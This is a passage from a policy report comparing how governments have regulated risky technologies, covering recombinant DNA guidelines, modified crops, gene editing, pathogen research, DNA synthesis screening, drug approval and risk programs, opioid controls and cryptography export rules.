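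The 1978 revision also made later ones easier. Anyone could propose a change, NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before an open committee meeting, and the director made the final decision. After that, NIH amended the rules about every three months. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) traces the steps. In January 1980 NIH eased the rules for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80 percent of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research. David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organizers, and a colleague proposed turning the remaining guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. In February 1982 the committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a simpler version that was still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

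By 1995 researchers had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented hazard to public health. According to Berg and Singer's *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995), most such work was by then unregulated, and good high schools taught it. If *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain used in early experiments, was harmless all along, the early containment rules probably prevented few accidents, if any. The rules guarded against a danger that nobody could yet rule out, and the public debate around them probably helped scientists avoid a harsher and less flexible law.

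The guidelines have lasted half a century. In August 2026 NIH published a draft replacement. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) says the draft would extend oversight to all biohazards while reducing bureaucracy for low-risk research. The draft would also cover privately funded experiments at any institution that receives NIH money.

### Human insulin, the first product

People with diabetes used to inject insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. In 1978 scientists at Genentech and the City of Hope medical center made human insulin in bacteria, using a gene they had built chemically. In October 1982, seven years after Asilomar, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug company Eli Lilly's version under the law that applies to any new medicine.

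The guidelines made some research harder. A Harvard team competing with Genentech wanted to work with natural human DNA, which required P4 containment under the rules. In 1978 the team flew to a British military laboratory that had it, and the experiment failed there. Genentech used an artificial gene, which fell under lighter rules.

Even so, the delay to patients was probably small. Berg and Singer recall that useful products took longer than scientists had predicted because the experiments were harder than expected, and that the number of products grew steadily only from the mid-1980s. Meanwhile, animal insulin kept people with diabetes alive. A seven-month pause in a field with no effective alternative treatment might have done much more harm.

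### Modified crops in the United States and Europe

The United States regulated genetically modified crops mostly through laws it already had. Under a framework announced in 1986, the Department of Agriculture judged whether a new plant might become a pest, the Environmental Protection Agency regulated plants that produced their own pesticide, and the FDA oversaw food safety, on the principle that the product mattered more than the technique. Farmers began planting modified crops on a large scale in 1996, and by 2004 these made up about 85 percent of American soybean acreage and nearly half of corn acreage.

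The European Union regulated the technique itself, and approvals stopped in 1998, although no law declared a halt. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing modified products. Consumers were already distrustful after the mad cow disease crisis, in which British officials had wrongly assured them that beef was safe. The EU passed the new rules in 2003 and approved a modified sweet corn in May 2004, though only for import. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel, ruling on complaints by the United States, Canada and Argentina, found that the halt had caused undue delay.

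European cultivation of modified crops never really recovered. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban it within their borders, and more than half did so. As of 2025 EU farmers grew only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, but they fed their animals large amounts of imported modified soy.

Estimates of what Europe gave up depend heavily on the crop and the place. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies in 2014 and found that modified crops raised yields by an average of 22 percent and reduced chemical pesticide use by 37 percent. The gains were larger in developing countries, where farmers often have fewer other ways to control pests, so Europe's own loss was probably smaller than these averages suggest. Europe's restrictions may also have harmed people elsewhere. During a food crisis in 2002, Zambia refused modified maize as food aid,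 partly for health reasons and partly to protect its exports to Europe.

The health benefits of the European halt appear to have been slight. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that food from modified crops was riskier than other food. They also found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious problem where farmers relied heavily on herbicide-tolerant crops. Europe avoided some of this problem, although better management of the crops might have avoided it too.

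Berg and Singer object to singling out the technique. Traditional breeding may introduce many unknown genetic changes, yet regulators imposed tougher requirements on plants with one precise, known change. This is a strong argument about safety, but European voters also worried about corporate control of seeds and the right to know what they were eating. Labeling could have met the second concern without a halt of nearly six years.

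### Was Asilomar too narrow?

Critics complained that the scientists at Asilomar had regulated themselves and kept the agenda narrow. Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the attendees as an elite group. Nearly all the scientists had a professional interest in continuing the research, and they discussed laboratory accidents but set aside weapons and the ethics of altering people. Erwin Chargaff, a prominent biochemist, also objected to the next stage, because he saw an irreconcilable conflict of interest in letting NIH regulate the research it funded.

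Berg and Singer reply that the organizers deliberately left out ethical and legal questions because they had little time, the applications were still speculative, and the possible danger to public health was more urgent. This is reasonable for human gene alteration, which nobody could do in 1975. It is less convincing for biological weapons, which the Soviet Union was about to pursue on a huge scale. As late as June 1982, the NIH committee decided against banning the use of recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, reasoning that the international convention already prohibited it.

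NIH gradually let outsiders into the oversight process. Its committee began as 14 scientists. By the end of 1978 it had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about matters such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each university's biosafety committee had to include two people from the surrounding community. Fredrickson had doubts about lay members at first but supported them once he saw that they eased the political tension.

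The fiftieth anniversary in 2025 reopened the argument. The historian of science J. Benjamin Hurlbut had for years criticized Asilomar as a model in which scientists decide which risks deserve attention and the public hears about them afterwards. In February 2025 about 300 people, including ethicists, social scientists and security specialists, met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. Their subjects included several that the 1975 meeting had avoided or could not have foreseen, such as biological weapons, AI, and "mirror life," hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. The participants issued separate appeals instead of a single set of rules, which was probably realistic because no single funder now has as much control over biotechnology as NIH had in 1975.

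### Heritable human genome editing

Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to all later generations. In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that many scientists thought such changes should not be considered without clear medical value and complete assurance of safety. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from the experiment was born the next year. Doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection, and the edits did not reproduce the natural mutation he was trying to copy. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally.

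In 2015, international scientific leaders declared that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. He Jiankui did so anyway. Gene editing had become cheap enough for many laboratories to use, and fertility clinics do not depend on a shared research funder.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called in the journal Nature for a global moratorium on heritable editing. Countries would allow no births from such editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, and found broad agreement among its own people. Laboratory research that did not lead to a pregnancy could continue.

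Baltimore, who had organized Asilomar with Berg, opposed a formal moratorium, as did Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the editing method. Opponents feared that a rigid ban would be hard to lift when the science improved, and preferred strict medical criteria. Both sides wanted no more gene-edited babies to be born for the time being, but they disagreed over whether society should first decide if heritable editing was acceptable at all, or whether experts should start defining the conditions for its use.

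Waiting has done relatively little harm so far, because most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can have embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. From 2015 on, the US Congress repeatedly barred the FDA from considering clinical trials of heritable editing. In May 2025, three organizations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members had a strong reason to support it, since another scandal might set back gene therapies that make no heritable changes.

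### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some virologists alter viruses to learn which changes would make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. The results might help health officials recognize a dangerous strain early, but an accident or theft could start an epidemic. In 2011 two teams reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year.

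The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. In December 2017, a review framework replaced the pause. Under it, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services would weigh the risks and benefits of proposals likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Only a handful of projects reached the panel, and critics objected that the department did not name the reviewers.

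A broader policy, issued in May 2024, made universities and funding agencies responsible for overseeing a wide range of risky experiments and required higher-level review of the most dangerous ones. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a new policy within 120 days.

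The new policy was more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) prohibits federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and is likely to produce any of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, weakening vaccine protection, and recreating an extinct pathogen. It also covers mirror organisms. Purely computational research remains eligible for funding unless it involves certain foreign countries or institutions.

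Research that might fall under the ban goes through several steps:

1. The lead scientist declares in writing whether the proposal could produce one of the seven outcomes.
2. If it could, the scientist and a committee at the university analyze its risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering funding it, they also submit a plan for changing the experiments so that no prohibited research takes place.
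4. A single independent board, which should normally take no more than 90 days, makes a recommendation to the agency.

Scientists or institutions that fail to report prohibited research can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists report no concern.

The 2026 policy is more restrictive than Asilomar's approach. The 1976 guidelines mostly specified how much containment an experiment needed. Under the 2026 policy, better containment cannot make prohibited research eligible, and the required safety plan must keep the research from entering the prohibited category. This caution makes sense for a virus that could cause a pandemic, since the harm from one escape might outweigh any benefit from the experiment.

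Deciding which research to restrict is difficult. Under the policy, reviewers no longer rely on a list of named pathogens but judge the likely consequences of the research and weigh them against possible medical benefits. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favored stricter rules, thinks the policy could be either too lax or too severe in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. The same report describes 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 and that remained paused under the new policy. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

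Microbiologists also worry about losing the benefits of the research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that the policy will weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. The society would rather invest in safer facilities and training. Neither side has good measurements to support its case, but research clearly suffers when a tuberculosis project waits more than a year for reviewers to decide whether it is dangerous. The short, narrow pause of 1974 largely avoided such delays.

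### Screening DNA orders

Another approach leaves most research alone and controls a material it needs. Many biologists order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, who can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes synthetic DNA as an outstanding chokepoint for this reason. Its goals for 2030 include having more than 80 percent of suppliers screen orders while keeping genetic material cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy.

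Concern grew after scientists synthesized poliovirus in 2002. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s for suppliers to use voluntarily. The government issued its first comprehensive guidance in 2010. In 2024 it required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. The May 2025 executive order also called for revising or replacing that framework.

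The replacement policy was released on 5 November 2026, amid growing concern that AI could make dangerous pathogens easier to create. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the main requirements. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorized. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and its penalties are similar to those for prohibited pathogen research.

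Screening burdens science much less than a ban does, because most orders have nothing to do with dangerous pathogens. It is also more selective, since a vaccine laboratory can explain why it has good reason to order a worrying sequence. But its protection is incomplete. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall points out that synthetic DNA is not the only route to a dangerous organism, and that the rules for new machines do not cover the many already in use. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports her view that governments should also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness. The bioengineer Drew Endy welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but is unsure whether NIST will have the money to do its part.

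The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. Conditions on grants worked well in the 1970s, when NIH paid for nearly all recombinant DNA research, but they cover much less of today's biotechnology industry. Major American suppliers support a law covering the whole market, partly because firms that screen compete with firms that save money by not screening. Two bipartisan bills were before Congress in November 2026. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the US.

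## How do drug laws keep risky medicines in use while limiting harm?

Conditions on research grants bind only the people who take the money. Drug law avoids this gap by controlling the sale of the product. In the United States, no company may sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, no matter who paid for the research, and most other countries have a similar rule. The FDA approves a medicine when it expects the benefits to outweigh the harms for a particular group of patients, so an approved medicine can still be dangerous. Many cancer drugs poison healthy cells, and too much morphine stops a patient's breathing.

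### Proof before sale

The company has to prove that its drug is safe and effective. After laboratory and animal tests, it asks the FDA for permission to test the drug in people. In phase 1, researchers look for a safe dose, usually in a few dozen volunteers. In phase 2, they treat up to several hundred patients to see whether the drug seems to work and what side effects it has. Phase 3 trials are larger, often with thousands of patients, and compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. FDA reviewers then examine the results, the manufacturing process and the wording of the label.

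The company seeks approval for a specific use, known as an indication. According to FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, it must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works for that use, as well as proof that it is safe. The company may advertise the drug only for approved uses. Doctors are less restricted and may prescribe it for other conditions, a practice known as off-label use.

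Waiting for proof also does harm when it keeps useful drugs from patients. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the requirement to prove effectiveness had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably better. Others replied that the decline had started earlier and had also happened abroad. In the 1980s people with AIDS, who could not wait years for complete trials, pressed the FDA to move faster. The FDA now approves some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence and requires companies to confirm the benefit afterwards.

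### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1956. Firms in dozens of other countries followed, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. Limited animal studies had suggested that it was not toxic. At the end of 1961, the doctors Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia linked the drug to missing or shortened limbs in newborns. Germany and several other countries took it off the market within months. By then about 10,000 affected children had been born, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*.

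Thalidomide never reached American pharmacies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, distrusted the safety data from the American applicant, Merrell, and kept asking for more. Global Health NOW recounts that the FDA had limited powers but could refuse a drug on safety grounds, and that Merrell eventually withdrew its application. Some Americans still took the drug because of a gap in the law. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that about 20,000 patients received it in an unregulated clinical trial. Officials later traced 17 affected American births to the drug, some through the trial and others through pills from abroad.

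Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962. Before then, a new drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object in time. The amendments required the company to show that the drug worked and the FDA to approve it before it could be sold. Companies also had to report harmful reactions, and the FDA gained more control over trials, factories and advertising. The agency also had to review whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone were effective.

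The best-known part of the law, the requirement to prove that a drug is effective, would not have stopped thalidomide, because it worked well as a sedative. The rules on drug trials and on reporting harm addressed the disaster more directly.

### How thalidomide came back

In 1965 the physician Jacob Sheskin reported that thalidomide relieved a painful inflammatory complication of leprosy. Brazil approved it for this use the same year. According to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*, the country did not publish rules for controlling the drug until 1997 and 1998. In the meantime the injuries returned, and in 1996 researchers described 34 affected children born in South America after 1965, mostly in areas where leprosy was common.

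The FDA approved thalidomide for the leprosy complication in July 1998, on the condition that its maker, Celgene, control every sale. Only registered doctors could prescribe it and only registered pharmacies could dispense it. The program requires the most from women who could become pregnant:

1. The doctor explains the risk, and the patient signs an agreement to follow the rules.
2. She uses two forms of contraception from a month before treatment until at least a month after it, and takes repeated pregnancy tests.
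3. She completes a confidential survey every month before the doctor can write a new prescription.
4. The pharmacy dispenses no more than four weeks' supply at a time, without automatic refills.
5. She returns any unused capsules.

Celgene had registered about 124,000 thalidomide patients by the end of 2004 and confirmed only a handful of pregnancies. That is a very good result, but only about 6,000 of these patients were women who could become pregnant. Many of the others were older people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors were already treating with thalidomide off-label. The FDA approved that use in 2006. A permanent ban would have denied these patients a useful treatment.

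Isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that also causes birth defects, was a harder test because many of its users are young women. An earlier program had not reduced pregnancies enough, so the drug's manufacturers created a stricter one, iPLEDGE, that registered everyone from wholesalers to patients in a central database. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* counts more than 4,600 reported pregnancies from 2006 to 2017. The annual pregnancy rate settled between 0.3 and 0.5 percent, and iPLEDGE did not clearly outperform the earlier program. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* notes that doctors prescribed isotretinoin far more widely than any other drug under such a strict program. Registration can ensure that a patient has heard the warning and taken a pregnancy test, but she may still use contraception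 incorrectly.

### Risk programs for other medicines

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA a general power to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), and thalidomide's program became one. Some REMS programs only send information to doctors, while others require certified prescribers, signed agreements, laboratory tests or a registry of patients. By 2020 there were more than 50 programs, which *Pharmacists and Contraception in the Inpatient Setting* describes as potentially overwhelming for people unfamiliar with the particular drug.

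The main burden on clinicians is paperwork. In Pharmacy Times' *The Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS) Program*, the oncologist Noa Biran describes prescribing lenalidomide, a close relative of thalidomide. The patient signs a form for the risk program while the clinic separately asks the insurer to approve payment.

Restricted distribution can also protect a monopoly. A generic manufacturer needs samples of the original drug to prove that its copy is equivalent. In 2014 one such manufacturer, Mylan, sued Celgene for allegedly using its safety program as an excuse to withhold samples. A 2019 law made it easier to demand them. In 2023 the FDA approved a separate but comparable risk program for generic thalidomide.

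The FDA sometimes removes these controls. In 2025 it ended the program for clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can dangerously lower white blood cell counts. Psychiatrists had long complained that missed paperwork was interrupting treatment for people who badly needed it.

### Two duties for narcotic drugs

Thalidomide has almost no appeal outside medicine, but opioids such as morphine are addictive. They relieve severe pain, yet governments have to worry about a black market as well as careless use. Members of the main treaty on narcotics, the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (1961), agree to limit these drugs "exclusively to medical and scientific purposes." They also recognize that narcotics are indispensable for relieving pain and that patients must have an adequate supply.

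The treaty's duty to limit drugs is stronger than its duty to keep them available. The limit is among the general obligations for governments, while availability appears in the preamble and in the instructions to the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), the 13-member body that oversees the system.

Each year every government estimates how much of each drug its country will need. The board examines the figures and can ask for an explanation. It may publish its own estimate if it disagrees, but it needs the government's consent to amend the official one. Boister, in *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, recounts that governments rejected an early proposal to let an international body revise their estimates without consent. The estimates then set a ceiling on each country's supply, which leaving aside special government stocks is roughly:

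*manufacture + imports ≤ medical and scientific use + use in making other drugs + exports + planned additions to stock*

If a country exceeds the ceiling, the board deducts the excess from the next year's allowance. A government that runs short can submit a supplementary estimate at any time. Manufacturers and traders need licenses. Governments report actual production, trade and use, so the board can compare these figures with the estimates. In 2024 the board handled more than 4,000 estimates covering over 1,500 tons of narcotics (INCB, 2025).

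The board considers this a success. UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026) reports the board's view that very little of the lawful supply reaches illegal markets. The board is judging its own system, but the claim is plausible for shipments between licensed firms, and the worst failures happened outside those shipments.

### Too little morphine in poor countries

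A commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet measured the shortage in *Alleviating the access abyss in palliative care and pain relief* (Knaul, Farmer and colleagues, 2017). Between 2010 and 2013, the world distributed the equivalent of 298.5 tonnes of morphine a year, of which low-income countries received 0.1 tonnes. The commission compared each country's supply with the number of patients who needed palliative care, which relieves suffering from serious illness.

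| Country | Opioids per patient in need, per year (mg of morphine or equivalent) | Share of estimated need |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 68,194 | 3,090% |
| United States | 55,704 | 3,150% |
| Mexico | 562 | 36% |
| China | 314 | 16% |
| Uganda | 53 | 11% |
| India | 43 | 4% |
| Haiti | 5.3 | 0.8% |
| Nigeria | 0.8 | 0.2% |

Supply has improved since then. *Opioids for Medical Use*, from the United Nations drugs office (UNODC), reports that availability per person in low- and middle-income countries rose by 263 percent between 2015 and 2024, but was still less than 6 percent of the level in rich countries. IDPC's *INCB recommends increased morphine production for palliative care* (2025) reports that manufacturers turn most morphine into codeine and other substances, leaving 33,547 kilograms for direct use in palliative care. The INCB estimates that the world needs at least 43,000 kilograms for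 minimally adequate care. Low- and middle-income countries used only 4,750 kilograms.

The world has enough raw material to make morphine, but INCB (2026) suggests that some governments may be submitting estimates below their real medical needs. A low estimate can perpetuate itself, because a country with few trained prescribers uses little morphine and then predicts that it will need little. *Calculating worldwide needs for morphine for pain in advanced cancer* (Clark, Crowther and colleagues, 2022) points out that INCB tracks estimates and consumption but not calculated need, which makes such a shortage hard to see.

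National rules and attitudes make the problem worse. *Perceptions of Barriers to Using Opioid Analgesics* lists overly strict laws, rules that allow only doctors to prescribe, and prescribers' fear of making mistakes among the barriers in several African countries. Price also matters, though less than one might expect. Knaul and colleagues calculated that closing the global gap would cost about $145 million a year at the lowest prices that some rich countries paid. Treating the pain of all seriously ill children under 15 in low-income countries would cost only $1 million a year. They called this a pittance beside the $100 billion a year governments spent enforcing drug prohibition. But poor countries often pay far more than the lowest price, and Rosa, Knaul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards opioid access without excess*, add that generic morphine earns manufacturers too little to interest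 them.

The treaty is therefore only partly to blame. It allows a government to ask for more morphine, and the Indian state of Kerala ended its shortages under the same treaty. But the system penalizes countries for exceeding their estimates and not for leaving patients in pain, which encourages officials to estimate low.

### Too many opioids in the United States

The American opioid epidemic began with legal pills, even though the United States licensed manufacturers, required prescriptions and FDA approval, and had production quotas set by the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). In 1995 the FDA approved OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, with a label that presented the risk of addiction as low. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* finds that no evidence supported this claim and describes how the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, marketed the drug aggressively. *Warning from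 Canada* (Furlan, Harvey and Chadha, 2020) reports that American oxycodone prescriptions rose by almost 500 percent between 1999 and 2011.

The DEA raised its quotas as demand grew. By 2013 it was allowing manufacturers to make more than four times as much oxycodone as in 2002, and it did not cut the quota significantly until 2017. The US Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) concluded in 2019 that the DEA had been slow to respond and had raised quotas while deaths were increasing. *Declining but Pronounced State-Level Disparities in Prescription Opioid Distribution* found that total quotas were about three times the amount that companies distributed in the 2010s. Quotas that high could hardly restrain manufacturers. The DEA also had a system for flagging suspicious orders from pharmacies and other dispensers, but very few companies sent it such reports, according to Anchorage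 Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply as overdose deaths* (2019).

International accounting could not reveal the problem either. Under the Single Convention, a drug counts as "consumed" once someone has supplied it for retail sale or medical use. Even when a licensed doctor prescribed far too many pills, the statistics counted them as medical consumption. This helps explain how diversion from the lawful trade could look very low while legal opioids were causing an epidemic.

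Opioids killed more than 400,000 Americans in the two decades before 2019. Heroin and then illegally made fentanyl caused a growing share of these deaths. Prescribing has declined since 2012, but many people were already addicted by then. Some economists attribute much of the rise in heroin deaths after 2010 to a new version of OxyContin that was harder to crush and abuse, which led users to switch drugs. Restricting a drug after legal access has made many people dependent on it may therefore do less good than limiting access from the start.

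In 2011 the FDA introduced a risk program for long-acting opioids that relied on manufacturers to train prescribers. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports accusations that the companies designed weak programs and played down problems. Thalidomide's maker had also run its own program, but that program's rules covered every prescription, and another thalidomide disaster would probably have ended sales. Opioid makers earned more when doctors prescribed more, and the resulting harm was easier to blame on people who misused the pills.

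### What restriction cost psychedelic research

In the 1950s and 1960s psychiatrists gave LSD to thousands of patients, though few of their studies would meet modern standards. Researchers also studied psilocybin, the active ingredient of "magic mushrooms." In 1970 Congress placed both in Schedule I, the category for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. A United Nations treaty imposed strict international controls the following year.

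Schedule I allows research but requires a special DEA registration and secure storage, and it deterred sponsors and universities. A drug could leave the category only if someone showed that it had a medical use, but being in the category made that hard to show. Human studies nearly stopped for two decades and then resumed slowly.

Two organizations completed applications to sell psilocybin as a medicine in late 2026. *Usona Files Psilocybin for Depression NDA as Race With Compass Tightens* (Psychedelic Alpha, 2026) reported on 2 November that the nonprofit Usona Institute had filed for major depression. A week later, Compass Pathways completed an application for depression that other treatments had failed to relieve, based on three trials with more than 1,000 participants (Derman, 2026, *COMP360 Psilocybin NDA Submitted to FDA for Treatment-Resistant Depression*). Compass had won a voucher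 for faster review, but *Looking Forward At COMP360 Psilocybin* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) notes reports that the FDA has shelved the voucher program, so both reviews may take longer. If the FDA approved either product, the DEA would have to move it out of Schedule I.

The benefit appears real but moderate. In the first of Compass's two phase 3 trials, one dose lowered scores on a 60-point depression scale by 3.6 points more than a placebo did. Participants can usually tell whether they have taken a psychedelic, which may exaggerate the difference. The FDA raised similar doubts in 2024 when it declined to approve MDMA, another Schedule I drug, for post-traumatic stress.

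Patients and doctors waited about half a century for trials large enough to show whether psilocybin works. Legal restrictions were only partly responsible, because companies also had little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on old compounds that were difficult to patent. Funding supervised research under a narrow legal exception could have produced an answer much sooner without putting the drug on general sale.

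### Paying for neglected medicines

Governments can also steer drug development by making a desired product more profitable. A company may ignore a rare disease because too few patients would buy a treatment, even if the science is promising. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offers tax credits, lower fees and seven years without competition from the same drug for the same disease. A drug generally qualifies if fewer than 200,000 Americans have the disease, or if the company could not expect to recover its costs. The drug must still pass FDA review. Thalidomide returned to the market as an orphan drug.

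By the FDA's count, companies developed only ten rare-disease treatments in the decade before the Orphan Drug Act, though another estimate is 34 between 1967 and 1983. RAPS's *FDA Analyst Counters Critiques of Orphan Drug Act* reports that the FDA approved 451 orphan drugs from 1983 to 2016. Scientific progress and expanding insurance coverage must explain some of this increase, but it is too large to dismiss the law's incentives as a cause. Still, AJMC's *Assessing the Impact of the Orphan Drug Act 40 Years Later* (2023) reports that only about 5 percent of rare diseases have an approved drug.

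Critics object to the prices of orphan drugs and to "salami-slicing," in which a company seeks separate orphan approvals for several subtypes of one disease. In 2022, 19 of the 100 best-selling prescription drugs in the United States were approved only for rare diseases. Some of these would probably have been profitable without help.

Companies respond to small details of such incentives. A 2022 law let Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, negotiate the prices of some drugs, but at first it exempted orphan drugs only if they treated a single rare disease. BioSpace's *IRA Leaves Orphan Drugs Stranded Even as Regulators Promise Progress* cites an industry-backed study that found the number of drugs gaining a second orphan designation fell 48 percent. Congress widened the exemption in 2025.

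### Features that made supervision possible

Drug regulators have a great advantage because medicines come in doses. They can count the capsules a factory makes, compare them with a pharmacy's orders and limit a patient to four weeks' supply. But counting helps only if someone uses the numbers, as the DEA's oversized quotas show. A defined use matters just as much, because researchers then know what to test and reviewers know which benefits to weigh against which harms. It would also be the hardest feature to reproduce under proposals to approve AI models like drugs. Approved uses vary widely in breadth. OxyContin's covered much of the market for pain relief, whereas thalidomide was first approved in the United States for a rare complication of leprosy.

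Licensed gatekeepers such as doctors apply these rules to individual patients. Doctors can lose their licenses, which gives the government leverage over them without having to monitor every clinic. But gatekeepers need accurate information and some independence from the seller, and many American doctors had neither when Purdue's salespeople visited them.

No trial can reveal every harm, so regulators also need reports from ordinary use and must be willing to act on them. Alert doctors exposed thalidomide's harms within about five years of its introduction. The FDA strengthened OxyContin's warnings in 2001, six years after approval, but prescriptions continued to rise for another decade.

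## Why did export controls on cryptography fail, and did they achieve anything?

Software is harder to control than drugs because anyone with a copy of a program can make another for almost nothing and send it abroad over a telephone line. The United States nevertheless spent about fifty years using export controls to try to keep strong encryption from reaching foreign users. The controls probably delayed its spread by years, which was their main purpose. But the internet made encryption necessary for ordinary business, so the United States gave up most of the controls in 2000.

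### How key length works

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a secret number, which a computer stores as a string of bits, each either 0 or 1. An eavesdropper who lacks the key can try every possible one until the message makes sense. If the scrambling method has no flaw, the difficulty of this search depends only on the number of possible keys, and each added bit doubles that number:

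*possible keys = 2ⁿ, for a key of n bits*

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had requested, describes how an MIT undergraduate broke a 40-bit key in January 1996. The student's $83,000 graphics computer tested about 830,000 keys a second and found the right one after eight days. At that speed, a search of every possible key would take:

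| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | About 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 340 trillion trillion trillion | About 13 trillion trillion years |

Going from 40 to 56 bits doubles the search time 16 times, making it 65,536 times longer. A rich opponent could still manage this, because a million computers like the student's could finish in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. At 128 bits, the same million computers would need 13 billion billion years.

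Customers could see that a longer key gave them much better protection for about the same price, which made any legal limit on key length hard to defend.

### The NSA and the academics

Until the 1970s, nearly all customers for encryption were military. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit method developed at IBM, to protect its sensitive but unclassified information. At about the same time, academics invented public-key cryptography, which online shopping still depends on. It lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key.

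The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, saw a threat to its work and, according to Vermeer, tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research. The organizers of one academic symposium were warned that their meeting would violate arms export rules. Newspapers reported that the agency was harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings.

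The government also sought the kind of power over cryptography that it had over nuclear information, which was secret by default under the 1946 law. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2005) call this effort a dramatic failure. The NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for an opinion on the risks to national security.

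Vermeer thinks the policy worked best in this period. From 1979 the NSA discussed its concerns in public, and academics came to accept that it had a legitimate interest, within limits. Banisar is more critical in *Stopping Science*, writing that the government threatened academic and private cryptographers and used export law to influence domestic policy. The two accounts mostly concern different things. Voluntary review left researchers free to publish, but the government kept its power over companies that wanted to sell encryption.

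### Encryption as a munition

US law put most encryption products on the Munitions List, alongside weapons. Exporters normally needed a license from the State Department that named the product and the customer. Officials could refuse even if the customer could easily buy something equivalent elsewhere, and no court could review the decision. The rules for goods on the Commerce Department's dual-use list were much more lenient. Commerce had to decide within 120 days, consider what foreign suppliers offered, and give specific grounds for a refusal.

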